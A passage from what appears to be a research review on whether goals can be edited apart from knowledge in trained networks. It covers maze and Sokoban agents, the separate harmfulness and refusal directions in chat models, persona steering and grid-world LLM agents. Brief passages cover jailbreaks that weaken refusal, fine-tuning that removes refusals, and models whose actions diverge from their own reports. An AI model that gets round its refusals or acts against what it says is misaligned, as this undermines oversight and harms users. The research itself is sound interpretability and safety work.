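Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes, where the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. A simple classifier using three distances, such as the distance from the cheese to the corner, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. Always predicting that the agent would reach it gives 71.4% accuracy. The researchers conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context.

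About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, that correspond to the layout of the maze. In 11 of them, high values mark the location of the cheese. The researchers replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from another maze and checked whether the agent's most likely move changed at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. It changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the location of the cheese.

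Setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a large positive value often made the agent ignore the real cheese and go to the corresponding part of the maze. It found its way there around the walls, so it was using its knowledge of the maze to reach a new target. The edit gave only partial control, scoring 0.647 on average in 13-by-13 mazes, where 1 means the agent is certain to take the path to the chosen square. Editing all 11 channels raised the score to 0.695. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

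The paper calls these channels goal representations, but a record of where the cheese is seems closer to a belief. In the toy agent's terms, the edit changes b and leaves g alone, so the agent still wants cheese but is wrong about where it is. This would explain why the agent sometimes ignores the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an edit can change an agent's knowledge without changing its goal than that an edit can change its goal.

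The choice between the cheese and the corner is a better candidate for a goal. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze, and a similar vector for the corner. Subtracting the cheese vector made the agent less likely to head for the cheese, and adding the corner vector made it more likely to head for the corner. Both effects appeared when they made the two edits together. But adding the cheese vector did not increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the corner vector did not reduce corner-seeking. Subtracting the cheese vector also often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the agent, so even this edit may have changed a belief.

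### Rewriting a plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, edited an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. Linear probes on the agent's activations could predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which side. Other probes could predict where it would push the boxes.

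The researchers then designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the squares of the short route, and the direction for the required move at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used directions of similar size from untrained probes.

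| Layer edited | Agent's route | Same, random directions | Box's route | Same, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each rate is an average over five probes and 200 levels made by rotating and mirroring 25 designs. For the agent's route, the success rates of the random directions had standard deviations above 30 percentage points.

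Because the agent had to solve the puzzle, these results show that it kept its skill and used it to carry out a plan it would not have chosen. But Bush and colleagues changed only the plan, not the final goal of getting the boxes onto the targets. Their result also limits what one can infer from Millidge's argument that model-free reinforcement learning produces no separate part that holds the goal. This agent is model-free, yet it developed a plan that researchers could read and edit.

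Designers can also build the separation into a network. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a network that predicts where an agent is going and has separate channels for the agent's beliefs and desires. Changing the belief channel to mark the agent's destination as closed, while keeping the desire channel fixed, reliably lowered the predicted probability of that destination, though the effect was fairly small. This result doesn't show whether ordinary training separates a network's own goals from its knowledge, because the designers built in the separation and the goals belong to the agents the network observes.

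### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

When a language model refuses to explain how to build a bomb, it may first judge the request harmful and then refuse for that reason. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 represent the judgement and the refusal separately.

The researchers read the residual stream at the last token of the user's request and again at the last token of the whole prompt. The chat format adds a few tokens between these two positions in every prompt. They chose these positions because models refused harmful requests much less often without the added tokens.

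The most informative requests are harmful ones that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. At the end of the request, the activations for accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt they were closer to those for other accepted requests. Similarly, the activations for refused harmless requests were closer to those for other harmless requests at the first position and to those for other refused requests at the second. The activations seem to reflect harmfulness at the first position and the model's response at the second. But the model might have misjudged some requests, so the researchers also intervened.

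They took the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the first position as the harmfulness direction, and obtained a refusal direction from the second position. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions is only about 0.1. Adding either direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so refusals alone cannot show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to which the model had to reply "Certainly" or "No". The typical answers were:

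| Request | Edit | Could it cause harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | No |
| Harmless | Add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Harmful | None | Certainly |
| Harmful | Subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| Harmful | Add the refusal direction | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changes the model's stated judgement, and without the extra question, the same edit makes the model refuse. We would expect this if the edit changed a belief but left the tendency to refuse harmful requests in place.

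The evidence that one can change refusal without changing the judgement is weaker. When the researchers added the refusal direction to a harmless request, the model still answered "No", which could mean that its judgement was unchanged. But "No" is also a typical refusal word, and the refusal direction makes such words more likely. The last row of the table suggests the second explanation, because a model whose judgement was unchanged should have answered "Certainly". Zhao has confirmed in an online discussion that the refusal rate reported for this task is the rate of "No" answers. A version of the test with neutral answers such as A and B would distinguish the two explanations. Kean and Boix-Adsera used a similar check in their logic experiment.

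Two other results support the separation without relying on this task. Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, reduced the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. A detector based on Qwen2's harmfulness signal was 75% accurate on harmful requests disguised by persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe text. Zhao and colleagues also report that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests left the internal harmfulness signal largely unchanged. Training can change an agent's beliefs and goals together, as in the toy agent, but here it mainly changed the response. The fine-tuned models may, however, have stopped using the signal for anything.

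Refusal is only a partial stand-in for caring about harm, since a model could refuse because its training rewarded refusals, without aiming to prevent harm. We would learn more by checking whether a model that recognises a danger also acts on it when it can't refuse, such as by choosing the safer of two plans. The study gives good evidence that models represent a judgement and a response to it separately, but it does not test whether someone could replace a goal.

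For safety, some separation may be undesirable, and *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that makes the harmfulness and refusal directions move together.

### Changing a model's character

A model's character influences many of its choices, so directions for character are closer to goals than a direction for refusal is. Zhong and Li (*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, 2026) found that a character direction and the refusal direction affect each other even though they are nearly perpendicular. This is another sign that directions can be distinct without being functionally independent.

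The most informative measurements of what happens to knowledge come from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three models play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and subtracted the average activation during role-play from the average activation when the models behaved normally. The result is a direction for how much a model is acting as its usual assistant character. They then prevented the activation from falling below a minimum along this direction:

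h → h − v · min(v · h − τ, 0)

Here v is a vector of length 1 along the direction and τ is the minimum. If τ is 5 and the activation's component is 3, the formula adds 2v. If the component is 7, it adds nothing.

The researchers applied this to 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful responses fell by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that assigned the model a persona to elicit harmful answers. Performance held steady on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly.

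An edit to character can therefore leave a wide range of knowledge intact, but this edit was mild. The researchers set the minimum near the value the models usually have when acting as assistants, and they found that practical and technical questions tend to keep models in that character, so the edit probably changes little while a model solves a maths problem. The researchers also chose the layers and the minimum by comparing the drop in harmful answers with performance on the same tests, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new tests.

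A harder test would push a model far from its usual character and then ask the same questions. Lu and colleagues made edits that pushed models in that direction, though not to measure their knowledge. When Qwen was asked where it came from while playing an economist, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. After the edit, it said it was born in São Paulo. It may have been playing the role more fully, or it may have lost access to a fact about itself, and we can't tell which from the answer alone. Very strong edits lowered output quality in general.

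*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports a broader test across several models, behaviours and steering strengths. Accuracy on MMLU (many academic subjects) and TriviaQA (factual recall) usually changed by less than five percentage points. The paper calls performance virtually unchanged, which is fair for most of the results, but the two largest changes were 8.5 and 12.3 points.

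Behaviours seem to be less separable from one another. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tested pairs of behaviours in three models and found that steering one behaviour significantly changed the other in 33% to 50% of pairs. Making Gemma-3-4B show more initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent affected nine. Steering in random directions barely changed the scores, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the side effects. Steering could therefore leave a model's factual knowledge intact but change what it pursues in several unintended ways.

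An edit may also change a model's words more than its actions. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) steered traits such as altruism in strategic games and found that the models' words did not always match their moves. As with the cheese vector, steering towards a trait and away from it had unequal effects, which suggests that altruism and its opposite may not lie along one line. A study of goals should therefore measure a model's choices as well as its descriptions of them.

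*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found some traits that could not be steered by the usual method. A direction taken from a related fine-tuned model could still work when that method had failed to find one. Failure to steer a trait is therefore only weak evidence that the model has no direction for it.

Most of these experiments test whether a model's knowledge survives a change of character, but not whether the model uses that knowledge for the new character's aims. In a bargaining game, for example, researchers could tell the model what the other player wants, steer it from selfishness to altruism, and check whether it starts to use that information for the other player's benefit. If it only became more generous in general, it would have kept its knowledge without using it for the new aim.

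### Removing coordinates that predict success

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) report the clearest case of an edit that harms one ability and spares another. They trained a probe to predict, before a model starts to answer a problem, whether its answer will be correct. The probe predicted success about as well from the 1% of residual-stream coordinates it weighted most heavily as from all of them. The paper calls the coordinates in that 1% "value neurons", although they have no nonlinearity of their own.

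The researchers then set the top 1% of coordinates (about 36 of 3,584) to zero in layer 2 of a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained for mathematical reasoning.

| Test | Mainly requires | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

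Removing a random 1% instead left the MATH500 score at 77.0%. Removing the coordinates most useful to a similar probe trained to predict the next token left it at 76.4%. In layer 5, removing the value neurons reduced the score to 1.2%, while the other two removals had almost no effect.

This is a single dissociation. The edit impairs reasoning and mostly spares recall, but the study includes no edit that does the reverse. Reasoning may be more fragile because it takes more steps. Suppose general damage gives each step a 4% chance of going wrong. One-step recall then succeeds 96% of the time, but a 20-step solution succeeds 0.96²⁰ ≈ 44% of the time. The random removals don't rule out this explanation, because they did hardly any damage.

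Even a double dissociation between these abilities would not show that goals and knowledge are separable. The probe predicts whether the model will answer correctly, and an estimate of one's own performance is a belief. A student can estimate her chance of passing an exam without caring whether she passes. To show that the coordinates hold a goal, researchers would have to edit them so that the model pursues a different aim, such as giving the shortest answer instead of the correct one.

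Xu and colleagues warn that the selected coordinates may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. This overlap would matter because the residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's output, and the Adam optimizer seems to be the main reason why large values collect on particular coordinates. If the whole model were rotated at random, these values would be spread over all the coordinates, and removing any 1% of them would remove only about 1% of the activation's squared length. Which coordinates are in the top 1% therefore depends on how the weights are written, even when the model computes the same function.

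Removing a very large coordinate can also change the size of all the others. Suppose one of 3,584 coordinates is 100 and the others have a typical size of 1. RMSNorm then divides the vector by √((100² + 3,583)/3,584), which is about 1.95. After the large coordinate is set to zero, RMSNorm divides by about 1, so the others reach the next block almost twice as large as before. This general damage could ruin a long calculation and leave simple recall mostly intact.

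The researchers found that mostly the same coordinates mattered across datasets, and in two models trained from the same starting model. They take this as a sign that value neurons are intrinsic to the models. But Kaul and colleagues found that outlier coordinates also stay the same across texts, so the result fits both explanations. Removing equally large coordinates that the probe ignores would be a good way to distinguish the two explanations.

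### Language-model agents in a grid world

In a grid world, researchers can compare a language model's actions with both its apparent knowledge and its assigned goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map with walls and a goal square. The model chose one move at a time.

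Some of the tests changed the destination through the prompt. Swapping the start and the goal on the same map did not significantly change how well the model navigated. The walls stayed in place, so the model could evidently use the same kind of information to reach a new destination. This is the simplest evidence of separability in this section, and it requires no access to activations. However, the model was told to perform this task, and its tendency to follow the prompt stayed the same throughout.

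That tendency competed with a tendency to pick up keys. When a key was necessary to open a door, the model always reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door and left the useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, some of its behaviour came from a habit attached to a kind of object, as in the toy agent that approaches berries and avoids wasps.

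Arghal and colleagues also used probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. A small nonlinear probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly, and its predicted positions for the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real map, 57.9% were optimal on the reconstructed one. They interpret this as the model acting sensibly on an inaccurate picture of the world.

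That interpretation is plausible, but the number is hard to judge without a baseline. Often two of the four moves bring the agent closer to the goal, so many mistakes would look sensible even on an unrelated map. The model's moves also agreed with the real map somewhat more often than with the reconstructed one, which suggests that the probe missed information the model was using.

Attempts to control the model through these activations mostly failed. The researchers copied activations from runs where the agent or goal was on a different square. This changed the model's choice of move only when they replaced all layers at once, and only at the map tokens or just before the answer. Replacing one layer at the positions where the probes had worked had no effect.

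Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, extended this work with 3,194 decisions by the same model on a map with a key and a door. They used probes to estimate where the model believed it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. From its choices, they also estimated how much it valued each situation. The belief-action gap is the value the model loses by not choosing the best move given its estimated beliefs:

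gap = (highest expected value of any move) − (expected value of the chosen move)

The average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to answer at once to 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing. Reasoning may bring the model's actions into line with its beliefs and preferences, but it also made the beliefs harder to decode. Before reasoning, the probe's top prediction for the agent's position was exactly right 34.8% of the time and within one square 95.5% of the time. Afterwards, these figures fell to 13.1% and 60.8%.

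This loss of precision could have reduced the gap. Suppose moving towards the goal is worth 1 and moving away from it is worth 0. If the probe assigns a probability of 1 to the agent being left of the goal, and the agent moves left, the gap is 1. If the probe assigns equal probabilities to left and right, both moves have an expected value of 0.5, so the gap is 0 whichever way the agent moves. The gap also fell, from 0.514 to 0.288, on decisions where all the probes were right both times, but their predictions became less certain there too.

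Another weakness is that the estimated preferences predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves on new data before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers fitted the preferences separately before and after reasoning, so a better fit could also have reduced the gap. The result is consistent with beliefs and preferences jointly guiding the model's actions, but it doesn't establish that the two are separate inside the model.

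Intervening on the activations also gave little control here. A probe at up to 12 tokens near the end of the reasoning could predict how settled the model's decision was.

| Edit at those tokens | Moves changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with the desired move | 3.6% |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replace a small subspace | 0% |
| Replace the whole activation in the best layer tested | 20.8% |

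Changing the text worked much better. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that choice every time if it had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases if that probability had been at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

These failed edits are poor evidence that goals and knowledge are inseparable, because they targeted a move, not a goal or a belief about the map. Also, replacing the entire activation at a set of tokens redirects the model only a fifth of the time, so editing a small part of that activation is unlikely to do much better. The model can still attend to the unchanged map and to its unchanged earlier reasoning.

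The study did find a few cases in which the model's actions conflicted with its knowledge. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but walked into it anyway. Of 682 changes in the model's preferred move, only 14 came with a change in whether any of six reports about the current situation was correct, so the reports explained few of the changes. A model's actions may therefore be guided by something other than what it reports, as in the experiment where a model called a cup red but sent it to the recipient for blue cups.

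### How far the results generalise

In a maze, a new goal can be just a new location. The maze network's activations are laid out like the maze, so a researcher who wants to send the agent somewhere knows which number to change. A language model has no such place to write "be honest" or "make as much money as possible". The successful maze and Sokoban edits therefore show that training can produce targets and plans that researchers can edit, but they give little reason to expect broader goals to be as easy to find.

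Scale could make separability easier or harder to demonstrate. A wider network has more room for nearly perpendicular directions, which should reduce the side effects of an edit. But a larger network may also hold the same information in more places. This was already a problem in the maze network, where editing 11 channels worked less well than moving the cheese. Many of the results come from one or two fairly small models, such as Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. Steele and colleagues' colour experiment gave noticeably different results on two models of about the same size, so even a careful result on one model is weak evidence about another.

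Simple tasks also make it easy to confuse a goal with an instruction. Language models can translate, summarise or criticise a text on request using much the same knowledge, so that knowledge is not tied to one task. But the goals that matter most for safety are those that persist when the instructions change, such as a tendency to obey, to please the user or to pursue something that nobody asked for. Of the studies here, those on character come closest to changing such a tendency, but their evidence that knowledge survives the change comes mostly from exam-style questions. A model could answer all of these correctly and still be unable to use its knowledge to pursue its new aim over a long task.
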